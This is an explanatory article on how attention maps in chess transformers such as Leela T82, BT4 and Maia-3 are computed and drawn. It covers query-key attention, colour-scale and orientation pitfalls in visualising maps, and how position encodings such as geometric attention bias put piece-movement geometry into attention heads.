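# Attention Maps in Chess Transformers: Reading Heads as Piece Movements

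## Chess networks with one token per square

A chess transformer is a neural network that receives a chess position and returns a probability for every move. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, operate on a list of vectors called tokens. A language model has one token for each fragment of text, while some chess networks have one for each of the 64 squares. The internals of these chess networks are unusually easy to draw because, when the network computes a number for each pair of tokens, the 64 numbers for one square fit on a chessboard. Some of these pictures look like the moves of a knight, a bishop, a rook or a king.

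The best-studied examples come from two families. Leela Chess Zero (Leela, or Lc0) is an open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network outputs move probabilities and an evaluation of the position, which a tree search uses to explore continuations. Maia-3, from the University of Toronto, predicts which move a human of a given strength would play, without any search. Researchers who study attention in Leela switch the search off and run the network once per position. The network still plays well without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites a bot that used only a Leela network's move probabilities and reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

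A chess square is named by its file (the column, a to h from White's left) and its rank (the row, 1 to 8 from White's end). Rooks move along files and ranks, bishops along diagonals, and queens along all three, until another piece blocks the way. A king moves one square in any direction. A knight moves two squares along a file or rank and one square sideways, jumping over any pieces in between. Pawns move forward and capture diagonally.

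A check is an attack on the king, which the opponent must answer immediately. A fork is one move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. A pin holds a piece in place, because moving it would expose something more valuable behind it. Elo is a rating computed from game results. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts the human range at roughly 500 to 3000, but notes that exact numbers differ between populations of players.

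### From a position to 64 vectors

The input to Leela T82, the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, includes twelve 8 by 8 bitmaps, one for each of the six piece types in each colour. Each bitmap has a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 everywhere else, so each square has twelve numbers, at most one of which is a 1. A few further channels encode information such as castling rights and have the same value on all 64 squares. A learned linear map turns each square's numbers, together with a code for the square's location, into a vector of 768 numbers called the square token.

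"Colour" here means the player to move and the opponent, rather than White and Black. The input code turns the board so that the player to move always sits at the same end, which means the network doesn't have to learn chess separately for each side. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) orders the tokens left to right and then bottom to top, so d4 is the 28th token when White is to move. When Black is to move, the 28th token is a different square, and software that draws attention maps has to turn the board back.

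Most of these networks receive the seven previous positions as well as the current one, and Maia-3 also receives both players' ratings. It represents each rating as a weighted sum of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for engine-level play. A rating of 1500, for example, is 70% of the first plus 30% of the second. Monroe and colleagues found that history helps predict human moves, with a 5-million-parameter Maia-3 matching 55.4% of them with it and 54.0% without it. Jenner and colleagues found that altering the history usually had little effect on T82's output but changed it a lot in some positions, for reasons they could not identify. They briefly retrained the network to work without history before running their experiments. In the other networks, two identical diagrams can in principle produce different attention maps.

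### What a layer does

The body of the network is a stack of layers, fifteen in the Leela networks and eight in Maia-3. Each layer has an attention sublayer and a small feed-forward network (MLP). Both compute an update for every square and add it to that square's running vector, known as the residual stream. By the middle of the network, the vector for d4 can hold much more information than "own knight stands here".

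The MLP processes each square separately, so attention has to carry information from one square to another. In *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* (2026), Litman infers that because a fork involves the squares of at least three pieces, the network can represent it only where attention has combined information from those squares. This is a good rule, but the Leela network BT4 is an exception. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress*, BT4 also feeds a compressed copy of the whole board into every square token before the first layer, so each token already contains some information about the other squares when attention begins.

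In the Leela networks, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream itself each time a layer adds to it, so the final vector is not a plain sum of the layers' outputs. Jenner and colleagues note that this complicates some interpretability techniques, though not the ones they used.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention sublayer contains several heads that work side by side. Each head has three learned matrices of its own, and with them it computes three vectors from every square token $\mathbf{x}$. The query vector represents the square as a receiver of information, the key vector represents it as a possible source, and the value vector is the material it would pass on. For query square $i$ and key square $j$, the attention logit is the dot product of the query of $i$ with the key of $j$, divided by the square root of $d$, the length of those two vectors:

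$$e_{ij} = \frac{(\mathbf{x}_i W^Q)\cdot(\mathbf{x}_j W^K)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Most of the networks below add a second term to this score, a geometric attention bias generated from the whole position. The softmax function then converts the 64 logits of query square $i$ into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{64}\exp(e_{ik})}$$

Finally the head adds up the value vectors of all 64 squares, each multiplied by its weight:

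$$\mathbf{z}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64}\alpha_{ij}\,(\mathbf{x}_j W^V)$$

The sublayer concatenates the outputs of all its heads, applies another linear map and adds the result to the residual stream of square $i$. An attention map shows the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for one query square, but it doesn't show the values, which determine what information moves to that square.

Every square can draw on all 64 squares, including itself, whereas a token in the text models behind chatbots cannot draw on later tokens. One head therefore produces 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for one position. T82 has 360 heads, which together produce about 1.5 million weights per position, or 23,040 board pictures, one for each square in each head. Nobody looks at all of them, and any published selection includes only a very small fraction.

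### One row with numbers

Take d4 as the query square. A knight there reaches eight squares on an otherwise empty board: b3, b5, c2, c6, e2, e6, f3 and f5. Suppose a head gives each of these a logit of 3 and gives the other 56 squares, d4 included, a logit of 0. The exponential of 3 is about 20.1 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the eight knight squares together receive

$$\frac{8 \times 20.1}{8 \times 20.1 + 56 \times 1} \approx 0.74$$

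of the weight. That is about 9.3% for each knight square and under half a percent for each of the rest. With all logits equal, every square would get 1/64, or 1.6%, and the eight together 12.5%.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between logits, so raising all 64 by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged. If the logits for the knight squares are higher than the rest by 1, those squares take 28% of the weight. A gap of 2 gives them 51%, and a gap of 5 about 95%. One head can therefore show a faint knight pattern and another a stark one when their logits differ by a few units.

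The sharpness of a map also depends on how many squares the knight can reach. From a1 it can reach only b3 and c2. With the same logit gap of 3, those two squares together receive 39% of the attention, and the other 62 share the remaining 61%. A head with the same preference for knight moves therefore looks sharp from the centre of the board and blurred from the corner, which is a reason to be careful when comparing maps for different query squares. The same logits would also give the same map for d4 whether or not a knight stood there.

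### How the network scores a move

After the last layer, the policy head turns the 64 final vectors into move probabilities. It computes two vectors for each square, a source vector for moves that start there and a target vector for moves that end there. The logit of a move is the dot product of the source vector of its start square and the target vector of its end square, so a knight move from d4 to f5 uses the source vector of d4 and the target vector of f5. The logits for all pairs of squares form a 64 by 64 table. T82 then sets the entries for illegal moves to minus infinity and applies a softmax to the rest to get the policy. A separate value head estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss.

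The operation computes a query-key product, as attention does, but mixes no values. Monroe and Chalmers describe it as a modified self-attention mechanism. The source and target squares are enough to specify nearly every move, including castling, which is encoded as a king move of two squares. Promotion, where a pawn reaches the far rank and becomes another piece, also requires a choice among four pieces, so the head adds four entries for each of the 8 × 8 pairs of squares between the last two ranks. Adding these 256 entries to the original 4,096 gives the 4,352 moves in Maia-3's policy.

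A move's logit depends only on the final vectors of its source and target squares, so any fact that bears on the move, such as a defender on the far side of the board, must reach one of those two squares by the end of the network. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, measured this effect in BT4. They broke the network's computation into many small units, each active on particular squares, and recorded how much removing each unit changed the probability of the top move. Over 1,000 random positions, the share of the total effect that came from units on the source and target squares rose with depth and approached 1 in the final layer. Jenner and colleagues found that the target square mattered more than the source in T82 and say they do not know why.

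### The networks and their labels

| Network | Layers | Heads per layer | Parameters | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela T82 | 15 | 24 | 109M | Output of an earlier Leela model's tree search |
| Leela BT4 | 15 | 32 | 191M | Output of Leela's tree search in self-play |
| CF-240M | 15 | 32 | 243M | Search output and results in 500 million Leela self-play games |
| Leela-CF | 15 | 32 | 191M | Search output and results in Leela self-play games from an April 2024 run |
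| Maia-3 5M | 8 | 8 | 5M | Human moves and results in Lichess blitz games, given both ratings |
| Maia-3 23M | 8 | 16 | 23M | Same as the 5M network |
| Maia-3 79M | 8 | 32 | 79M | Same as the 5M network |

The Leela networks and CF-240M learn to reproduce in one pass what a search found after examining many positions, while the Maia-3 networks learn to reproduce human moves, including mistakes. Monroe and colleagues sampled Maia-3's training games so that weak and strong players carry equal weight. The largest Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves on their test set. A head that helps predict a 1200-rated player's blunder would help Maia-3 but not Leela, so a finding about one family is at best a hypothesis about the other.

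"Chessformer" refers to two designs with different position encodings, the 2024 one behind CF-240M and the 2026 one behind Leela-CF and Maia-3. Monroe and colleagues use "Maia-3" for both the whole family and its largest member, the 79M network, while Litman uses it for the 5M network in some experiments and the 23M network in others. BT4 and Leela-CF have the same number of layers and heads and nearly the same parameter count, but they come from separate training runs, so heads with the same number in the two networks have no particular relation.

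A label such as L5H2 means layer 5, head 2, but sources differ on whether counting starts from 0 or 1. Litman (2026) numbers the eight layers of the 23M Maia-3 from 0 to 7 in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. Litman's *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026) uses the same convention for the 5M network, so the head labeled l5h5 is in the sixth layer. Monroe and colleagues also start from 0, as do Lin and colleagues for BT4. Monroe and Chalmers cite a layer 15 in a network of fifteen layers, so they start from 1. Lc0 gives layer numbers for BT4 without saying which convention it follows.

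The most awkward label is L12H12 in T82. Jenner and colleagues describe it as the 12th head in the 12th layer, but the axes of their plot of heads start at 0, which would make it the 13th head in the 13th layer. Head numbering is generally harder to determine than layer numbering. In CF-240M, for example, a reference to head 0 or head 32 would settle it, but Monroe and Chalmers mention neither. Anyone redrawing a published map will probably need to check the neighbouring head and layer too.

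## How an attention atlas is drawn

An attention atlas lays out all 4,096 attention weights that one head computes for one position. It looks like a chessboard in which every square contains a smaller chessboard. The small board at d4, for example, is the attention map for query square d4.

### From a position to 64 boards

Drawing a map takes a few lines of code. lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps*, a tutorial for an open-source Python library that loads Leela networks, shows the steps on the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The input is a middlegame position with White to move, written in FEN, the standard text notation for chess positions. The code runs the network once and keeps the attention weights of all fifteen layers. Each layer has 24 × 64 × 64 attention weights, for 24 heads, 64 query squares and 64 key squares. The code then selects the 64 × 64 matrix for layer 9, head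 5 (both counted from 0), and from that matrix the row for f3, where White has a knight.

That row is a list of 64 weights in the network's square order. Counting from 0, a square's place in the list is

$$8 \times (\text{rank} - 1) + (\text{file} - 1)$$

with the a-file as file 1, so a1 is number 0, h1 is 7, a2 is 8 and f3 is 21. To fold the row into a board, the software puts the first eight weights on the first rank, the next eight on the second, and so on. The tutorial stops there, with one coloured board. An atlas repeats the last step for the other 63 rows and places each board where its query square lies.

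The unfolded matrix contains the same numbers as the atlas, but the chess geometry is harder to see. A knight's move changes the square number by 6, 10, 15 or 17, so a head that gives more weight to squares a knight's move away appears in the matrix as eight broken stripes parallel to the diagonal. In an atlas, these stripes become a ring of up to eight squares around each query square.

T82 produces 23,040 boards for one position, which would take 32 hours to look through at five seconds each. Atlases gather them into 360 sheets, which is still too many to print. CF-240M has 480 heads and so produces 30,720 boards per position, of which Monroe and Chalmers print eight. Publishing a single board involves choosing a position, a head and a query square, and publishing a whole atlas removes only the choice of query square.

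A FEN contains none of the earlier positions that most of these networks expect, so the software must supply them. Monroe and colleagues fill any gap in the history with copies of the earliest position available. lczerolens offers several input encodings, including one that repeats the current position and one that fills the history with zeros. For Maia-3, Litman prints the rating, 2400, above the atlases.

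### Rows or columns, logits or weights

Each row of the matrix belongs to a query square and each column to a key square. Drawing a row as a board shows which squares the query square takes information from, and drawing a column shows which squares take information from the key square. The weights in a row sum to 1, but those in a column can sum to anything from almost 0, if no square attends much to that key, to almost 64, if every square attends almost entirely to it.

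The two boards differ even for a symmetrical relation such as the knight's move. If a head again gives every knight move a logit of 3 and everything else 0, the weight on b3 in the row for a1 is 19.7%, while the weight on a1 in the row for b3 is 11.3%, because b3 has six knight moves and a1 has two. The difference is much larger for a head that attends to the enemy queen from all over the board. Its fixed-query atlas has 64 nearly identical boards with one bright square each, and its fixed-key atlas has one bright board and 63 dark ones.

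Published maps of these networks fix the query, though their captions can be confusing. According to Lc0, the highlighted square receives the signal. Litman's caption reads "each board is the attention weights from the square it sits on". Here "from" means that the square is the query, so information flows into it rather than out of it.

Most maps show weights, but some show logits, and a pattern can be obvious in one and invisible in the other. Suppose that in the row for d4, one square has a logit of 8, the eight knight squares have 3 and the remaining 55 have 0. After softmax, the first square has 93.3% of the weight, each knight square 0.6% and each of the rest 0.03%. A weight map shows one bright square on a dark board, while a logit map also shows a clear knight pattern, even though those eight squares together receive only 5% of the attention. Weight maps better show how much each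 square contributes, but logit maps better show what the head has learned to distinguish, because softmax nearly erases differences among low-scoring squares.

### Colour scales

The colour scale probably changes a map more than any other choice. A common default sets the ends of the scale to the lowest and highest values on each board. lczerolens does this unless the user sets the limits.

Suppose a head gives the eight squares a knight can reach from d4 a logit of 0.1 and all other squares 0. Each knight square gets 1.70% of the weight and each other square 1.54%. Because the board contains only two values, the software paints the eight knight squares in the brightest colour and the other 56 in the darkest. The resulting knight pattern is identical to that of a head with a logit gap of 5.

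| Logit gap | Weight of each knight square | Weight of each other square | Place on a per-board scale | Place on a shared scale from 0 to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.70% | 1.54% | 100% and 0% | 14% and 13% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 0.46% | 100% and 0% | 77% and 4% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 0.08% | 100% and 0% | 99% and 1% |

The last two columns show how far up the colour scale the knight squares and the other squares lie. On the shared scale, the first head's board is almost a single colour. Real rows contain many different values, so the effect is rarely this complete, but a per-board scale always stretches a faint preference or noise over the full range of colours.

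A shared colour scale can also mislead. With a logit gap of 3, the knight squares on the a1 board (19.7% each) look brighter than those on the d4 board (9.3% each), although d4 gives knight squares nearly twice as much total attention. A single square with 90% weight anywhere in the atlas can make the other 63 boards look blank. A numbered colour bar removes most of the ambiguity, and lczerolens returns one with each board. Monroe and Chalmers describe their colours only as purple for small weights and yellow for large ones.

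Colours mean different things in different tools. The default scale in lczerolens runs from blue through pale yellow to red, so yellow is the middle of its scale but the top of Monroe and Chalmers's. Red marks the largest weights in lczerolens and the query square in their figures. lczerolens can also centre the scale on zero, which its tutorial does for gradients because they can be negative. Attention weights are never negative, so they would use only the yellow-to-red half of that scale.

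### Orientation and averaging

When Black is to move, the software has to reverse how the input code reoriented the board. If the input code mirrors the ranks, the token that stands for d4 with White to move stands for d5 with Black to move. If it rotates the board by 180 degrees, the same token stands for e5 with Black to move. lczerolens has a setting for each case and a third for data that is already the right way round.

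If the software fails to undo the mirroring of the board, the error is easy to miss in heads that follow piece movements. A mirrored knight's move is still a knight's move, so the knight pattern stays intact but appears around the wrong square. The same is true of rooks, bishops and kings. The error is visible only when a head responds to pieces, because the bright squares then don't match the pieces on the diagram, or when it follows pawn moves, which have a direction.

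Some researchers average a head's maps over many positions instead of showing the map for one. This averages out details specific to a single position, but the result may not match the map from any actual position. If a head attends to the enemy queen, its average map shows where queens tend to stand, perhaps with a bright spot on the queen's starting square. Researchers also have to average the maps in the network's own square order, because otherwise the weights from positions with Black to move land on mirrored squares.

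An average map hides more when the rows behind it vary more. Monroe and colleagues measured this variation in Maia-3 on 30,000 positions from Lichess blitz games, separately for the two parts of the attention logit. For each head and query square, they correlated the rows from different positions. The mean correlation was 0.770 for the geometric attention bias (GAB) and 0.230 for dot-product attention. An average GAB map therefore usually resembles the individual maps, while an average dot-product map may resemble few of them. Some heads are exceptions. Monroe and colleagues show one in Leela-CF whose GAB map changes from a broad range of piece moves early in the game to king moves late in it, and an average over whole games would mix the two.

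### Showing the two parts separately

Where a network adds GAB to the dot-product logits, software can draw three boards for each query square, showing the dot-product logits, the GAB, and the combined result. Monroe and colleagues do this for a white rook on c1. The dot-product board highlights important pieces, and the GAB board highlights squares a rook's move away. The combined board highlights a pinned black knight on c5, which is also highlighted on both of the other boards.

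The combination is stronger than the separate boards suggest. Adding logits multiplies their exponentials. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that softmax would give using the dot product alone and $b_{ij}$ the weight using GAB alone, the final weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{64} a_{ik}\,b_{ik}}$$

Suppose GAB gives a logit of 3 to each of the 14 squares a rook can reach on an empty board, the dot product gives 3 to each of five important pieces, and one piece is in both groups. That piece's square would get 6% of the weight from GAB alone, 13% from the dot product alone, and 51% from the two together. The final map would show one bright square and little trace of the rook geometry that helped to select it.

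Dot-product attention and GAB also produce very different atlases. Monroe and colleagues correlated the rows of different query squares within the same position and found a mean of 0.816 for dot-product attention and 0.005 for GAB. The 64 boards in a dot-product atlas therefore tend to look nearly the same. The boards in a GAB atlas differ, as they must if the head follows piece moves. For example, a knight on d4 can't reach any of the squares that a knight on d5 can.

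Not every network allows this split. CF-240M adds learned position vectors to the queries and keys before it multiplies them, so it has no separate table of position scores to draw.

### The software

Lc0 made the maps of BT4 with a tool by a developer who goes by j33. Monroe's later lc0-attention-visualizer produced the maps of CF-240M. In the published pictures from both tools, each board shows one head and one highlighted query square, so a reader sees only one of the matrix's 64 rows.

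Jenner and colleagues released leela-interp, a code package mainly for rerunning their experiments. Its instructions point to the network file, a set of chess puzzles and a second network with random weights for comparison. lczerolens can load the same network and draw its attention maps. A 2024 draft blog post by the lczerolens developer, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead*, is named after the paper and gives the exact network file, T82-768x15x24h-swa-5230000. In that name, 768x15x24h gives the vector length, the number of layers and the number of heads. The post also suggests a related network that readers can download instead, in a file ending in 5264000. Related networks can have different attention weights, so matching a published map exactly requires the original file.

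Litman's chessformer_lens (2026) draws full atlases using one analysis engine with three front ends: an interactive app, a plotting module and a set of notebook widgets. It can also separate GAB from dot-product attention, show how move scores change from layer to layer, and remove a head to see how the output changes. One exercise in the release post is to load a position with a queen sacrifice into the app and find the head that matters most to that move. The map and the removal test are in the same window, so a user can immediately test an interpretation of the map. So far the library supports only Maia-3.

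### Networks whose tokens are not squares

An attention map fits on a chessboard only because the tokens are squares. In Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3, the tokens are channels, each a feature that earlier layers compute over the whole board, so each row of the attention matrix has one weight per channel rather than one per square. Monroe and colleagues also describe a network with 77 tokens, 64 for the squares and 13 for other information about the position. A board can show 64 of the 77 weights in each row of that network's attention matrix, but those 64 don't sum to 1.

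Some models read a game as a list of moves. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar studied a language model that represents each move by two tokens, its start square and its end square, so the knight move b1 to c3 becomes the tokens b1 and c3. They ran the model on the first 20 tokens of each of 1,000 games, which cover five moves by each player. For each of the model's 144 heads, they averaged the attention across games into a 20 by 20 grid of token positions.

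The patterns Davis and Sukthankar found follow the repeating order of the notation. In a "checkers" head, start squares attend to earlier start squares and end squares to earlier end squares, which makes the grid look like a checkerboard. They counted 20 of the more common "big checkers" heads, in which attention goes to whole moves by one player. Averaging suits these patterns because the order repeats in the same way in every game. It would blur any head whose attention depends on the board position, and they suggest this is why three heads in the last layer look shapeless.

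These weights could be drawn on a chessboard, because the tokens are named after squares. But a square that several pieces have visited has several tokens, so whoever draws the map has to decide whether to add up their weights or keep only the latest. A king that has not moved has no token. The board would therefore show the squares used in earlier moves, and many of the pieces would be missing. Davis and Sukthankar print chessboards that look much like attention maps, but the colours show which square the model would predict next if it stopped at a given layer.

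The projection is simpler in Othello, where players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board and never move them afterwards, so each move corresponds to exactly one square. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained transformers known as Othello-GPT on sequences of these moves. Many heads in their eight-layer model attend to every second move, and therefore to one player's moves. They drew the attention of two of these heads on the board for the first 24 moves of a game, outlining the latest move in black and, unlike Monroe, using dark shades for large weights.

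Such a head selects moves by whose turn it was, but on the board its attention falls on scattered squares, where a reader could easily look for a spatial rule. The discs on those squares may no longer have the same colour, since a move in Othello turns over the opponent's discs that it encloses. Hazineh and colleagues also found that in the later layers, heads of this type attend mostly to recent moves. On a board, that would look like a pattern losing some of its squares, though nothing about its geometry has changed.

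After 24 moves in Othello, only 24 squares have a token, so no head can attend to the 36 empty squares or the four central squares, which hold discs before the first move. In Leela and Maia-3, every square has a token even if it is empty, so a ring of knight squares can appear on an empty part of the board. The query also differs. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence that models with move tokens rebuild the whole board at each token, so the marked square in an Othello picture stands for both the latest move and whatever the network has computed about the entire position.

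## How network design puts piece geometry into attention

If a square's token contained only the piece on that square, no head in the first layer could produce a knight pattern. All empty squares would have the same token, so a head would give them all the same logit, whether they lay a knight's move away or in the far corner. A transformer therefore needs a position encoding, a set of numbers that distinguishes tokens by location. In *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018) report that their translation model scored 12.5 without position information and 25.8 with it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

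Every encoding tried in these chess networks allows attention heads to form knight-move patterns. The encodings differ in how easily a network can learn such a pattern and in whether the pattern can change with the board position.

### Absolute position embeddings

The simplest encoding gives each of the 64 squares its own learned vector $\mathbf{c}_i$ and adds it to the square token. In the version that Monroe and Chalmers tested, the attention logit becomes

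$$e_{ij} = \frac{((\mathbf{x}_i+\mathbf{c}_i)W^Q)\cdot((\mathbf{x}_j+\mathbf{c}_j)W^K)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, $(\mathbf{c}_iW^Q)\cdot(\mathbf{c}_jW^K)$, depends only on where the two squares are, so it is a fixed 64 by 64 table of scores.

That table can hold a knight pattern. A knight moves one square in one direction and two in the other, so the squared distance $D^2$ between the two ends of its move is 1² + 2² = 5, and no other pair of squares is that distance apart. The score $-3(D^2-5)^2$ is therefore 0 for every knight's move and −3 or lower for every other pair. Written out in coordinates, the score is a sum of ten products, each pairing a number that depends on the query square with one that depends on the key square. This makes it a dot product of two vectors of length ten, which fit within the length-32 query and key vectors in T82, BT4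 and Leela-CF. With these scores, the eight squares a knight can reach from d4 would receive 98% of the attention weight from d4.

Absolute embeddings can represent heads that follow knight's moves, but they do little to make those heads easier to learn. The board has 336 knight's moves, counting each direction separately, and nothing in the design links the move d4-f5 with e4-g5, though both have the same shape. Training has to adjust 64 separate vectors until all 336 pairs score high.

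### Relative biases

Relative encodings make the attention score depend on the displacement from one token to the other. In text, the displacement is a single number, such as "three words back". If the squares of a chessboard are numbered in one line, this method fails at the edges of the board. With a1 as 0, d4 is 27 and f5 is 37, so adding 10 is a knight's move. But g1 is 6, and adding 10 gives 16, which is a3, six files away. A one-dimensional encoding has to give both pairs the same score. Of the 416 ordered pairs whose numbers differ by 6, 10, 15 or 17, 336 are knight's moves and the other 80 wrap around the edge.

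Monroe and colleagues raise a similar objection to DeepMind's 77-token network. They say it uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's place in the list. They argue that this weakens attention most between opposite corners, even though those corners lie on a main diagonal. However, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, who built the network, write in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that they used learned positional encodings. If these were ordinary absolute embeddings, the objection fails, because these impose no order on the squares.

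The two-dimensional version solves the edge problem. Each head has a table $f$ with one entry for every displacement of $a$ files and $b$ ranks, and adds the matching entry to the logit:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(\mathbf{x}_iW^Q)\cdot(\mathbf{x}_jW^K)}{\sqrt{d}} + f_{a,b}$$

Both $a$ and $b$ run from −7 to 7, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 entries. Knight moves correspond to eight of them, (±1, ±2) and (±2, ±1). King moves also correspond to eight, and bishop and rook moves to 28 each. If training raises the eight knight entries to 3 and leaves the rest at 0, the head has a knight pattern around each of the 64 squares.

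The table treats a displacement the same way everywhere on the board. A pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank, but the entry for (0, 2) covers e5 to e7 as well as e2 to e4. The scores also stay the same wherever the pieces are. A rook's 28 entries still cover squares behind a piece that blocks its path, and the squares a knight's move from d4 get the same scores whether or not a knight is on d4. Only the dot product can make attention depend on the pieces.

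### Position vectors inside the dot product

Shaw and colleagues' scheme lets location and content interact. Their original version, designed for text, adds one learned vector for each displacement to the key and another to the value. All displacements beyond a chosen limit share one vector. In translation, a limit of two words worked about as well as one of 256, but on a chessboard, a limit of two squares would make it hard to follow a rook along a file.

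Monroe and Chalmers adapted the scheme for CF-240M. They use vectors for pairs of squares and add one to the query as well:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(\mathbf{x}_iW^Q+\mathbf{a}^Q_{ij})\cdot(\mathbf{x}_jW^K+\mathbf{a}^K_{ij})}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Multiplying this out gives the ordinary dot product plus three new terms. The product of $\mathbf{a}^Q_{ij}$ and $\mathbf{a}^K_{ij}$ is a fixed score for the pair of squares, like an entry in a bias table. The product of the query with $\mathbf{a}^K_{ij}$ makes the geometry depend on what stands on the query square. For example, a knight on d4 could produce a query that scores high with the vectors for knight's moves, and the resulting ring of attention would disappear when the knight left. The product of $\mathbf{a}^Q_{ij}$ with the key does the same for the key square. A head could use this term to pick out enemy knights a knight's move away and enemy bishops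 on the diagonals in one map.

The scheme also changes what the head passes on:

$$\mathbf{z}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{64}\alpha_{ij}\,(\mathbf{x}_jW^V+\mathbf{a}^V_{ij})$$

Information that reaches d4 can thus include the direction and distance it came from, which an attention map doesn't show. Shaw and colleagues found that translation scored 25.8 BLEU with or without this part. A separate vector for every pair of tokens would add a lot of overhead for a long text, but Monroe and Chalmers call the overhead negligible for 64 squares.

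### A fixed table for each head

Leela's first chess-specific encoding was simpler. According to Lc0, it gave each head a trainable 64 by 64 table of biases and added it to the logits before softmax. Each head then has 4,096 position scores, one for every ordered pair of squares, rather than 225 scores for displacements. The table can therefore raise the score for e2 to e4 without raising the score for e5 to e7. But equal displacements no longer share a score, so training has to raise each of the 336 entries for knight moves separately.

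Lc0's developers report that a network with these tables played as if it were 50% larger, with almost no loss of speed. But the tables were the same in every position, and the developers reasoned that distant squares should exchange less information in a closed position, where pawns block the lines, than in an open one.

### Geometric attention bias

GAB, which Leela's developers call smolgen, generates a new table for every head in every position. With the typical sizes in Lc0's description, a linear map first shortens each of the 64 square tokens to 32 numbers. The shortened tokens are concatenated into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which another layer compresses to 256. This shorter vector summarizes the whole board, and a further layer uses it to compute 256 mixing coefficients for each head.

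The coefficients apply to 256 templates, each a 64 by 64 table of learned scores. The head multiplies every template by its coefficient and adds up the results. If $u^h_m$ is the coefficient of head $h$ for template $T^m$, then, leaving out normalisation steps, the bias and the final logit are

$$B^h_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{256}u^h_m\,T^m_{ij} \qquad\qquad e^h_{ij}=\frac{(\mathbf{x}_iW^Q)\cdot(\mathbf{x}_jW^K)}{\sqrt{d}}+B^h_{ij}$$

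The coefficients change with the position, while the templates stay fixed once training ends. All layers share the templates. Leela-CF has 480 heads and only 256 templates, so each head cannot have its own. The templates contain about 1.05 million numbers, whereas a fixed table for each head would take 1.97 million.

Suppose one template has a 1 for every knight move and 0 elsewhere, and another does the same for king moves. A head with coefficients 3 and 0 then has a knight pattern, which becomes a king pattern if the coefficients change to 0 and 3. Such a change would explain the Leela-CF head whose GAB map shifts from many kinds of piece moves to king moves late in the game. Real templates don't have to resemble any piece's moves, because several that don't can still add up to a knight pattern.

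The smallest Maia-3 and Leela-CF summarize the position with less computation by averaging the 64 square tokens instead of shortening them and joining them end to end. Monroe and colleagues estimate that this lowers move-matching accuracy in small human-move models by about 0.2%. An average can easily convey how many pieces remain, but it conveys where each one stands less directly. This fits their observation that GAB responds mainly to global features, such as the stage of the game, rather than to the locations of individual pieces. It also fits the finding that a head's GAB maps vary less between positions than its dot-product maps.

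Lc0 reports that smolgen made the network play as if it were another 50% larger, at the price of 10% in speed.

### The rook on c1

In the earlier example from Monroe and colleagues, the dot product gives higher logits to important pieces, and GAB gives higher logits to squares a rook could move to from c1. Together, they single out the pinned black knight on c5. Neither part alone has to compute that the rook bears on the knight. Adding the logits works much like requiring a square to meet both conditions, though the head contains no explicit rule for this.

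A single attention map can't show whether the pin matters, because c5 would be bright whether the dot product responds to pinned pieces, to knights or to any valuable enemy piece. Moving the piece behind the knight off the line of the pin would remove the pin and leave the rest of the position almost unchanged. If c5 stayed equally bright, the pin was probably irrelevant to this head.

It is also unclear whether the pattern around c1 depends on the rook there. GAB generates scores for all 64 query squares from one summary of the board, so it could produce a rook pattern around c1 without a rook on that square. Replacing the rook with a bishop would test this.

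### What T82 receives from its designers

The encodings described so far can store geometry, which the network learns during training. T82 has smolgen too, but its input already includes part of the geometry. According to Jenner and colleagues, each of its square tokens includes 64 binary values that mark the squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of the same network, gives the exact values as 1 if any piece could make the move regardless of the current position, 0 if none could, and −1 for the square itself.

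For d4 this gives 35 ones, one −1 and 28 zeros. A queen could reach 27 of the squares marked with ones and a knight the other eight. The queen's moves already include those of kings and pawns. Across the board, the table marks 1,792 of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares as possible moves. Each square's 64 values join the 112 numbers that describe the pieces and the state of the game, and a learned map turns all 176 into the square token.

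The table doesn't record which piece makes a move. The entry from d4 to f5, a knight's move, is 1, and so is the entry from d4 to d8, a rook's move. T82 still had to learn to separate the eight knight squares from the other 27. But it didn't learn its knight patterns from scratch, because it started with a list of the pairs that matter, which excludes more than half the board's pairs.

The table's contribution to the piece-movement heads is unknown. Jenner and colleagues think the precise encoding probably matters little, since the network can learn how best to embed the information. They don't examine where T82's attention patterns come from and use only the final attention weights, which combine smolgen and the dot product. To measure the table's effect, someone would have to train the same network without it and count the piece-movement heads in both.

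Leela's developers make a stronger claim for BT4. They write that the model learns its patterns "from scratch just from the gradient signal" and that the only human intervention is the choice of architecture. This doesn't contradict the account of T82, because the two networks have different inputs. The developers list BT4's inputs as the pieces on each square in the current and past positions, castling and en passant information, a move counter, repetition flags and a learnable positional embedding, with no reachability table. The claim is plausible for BT4 but shouldn't be extended to T82, the network in which Jenner and colleagues identified their piece-movement heads.

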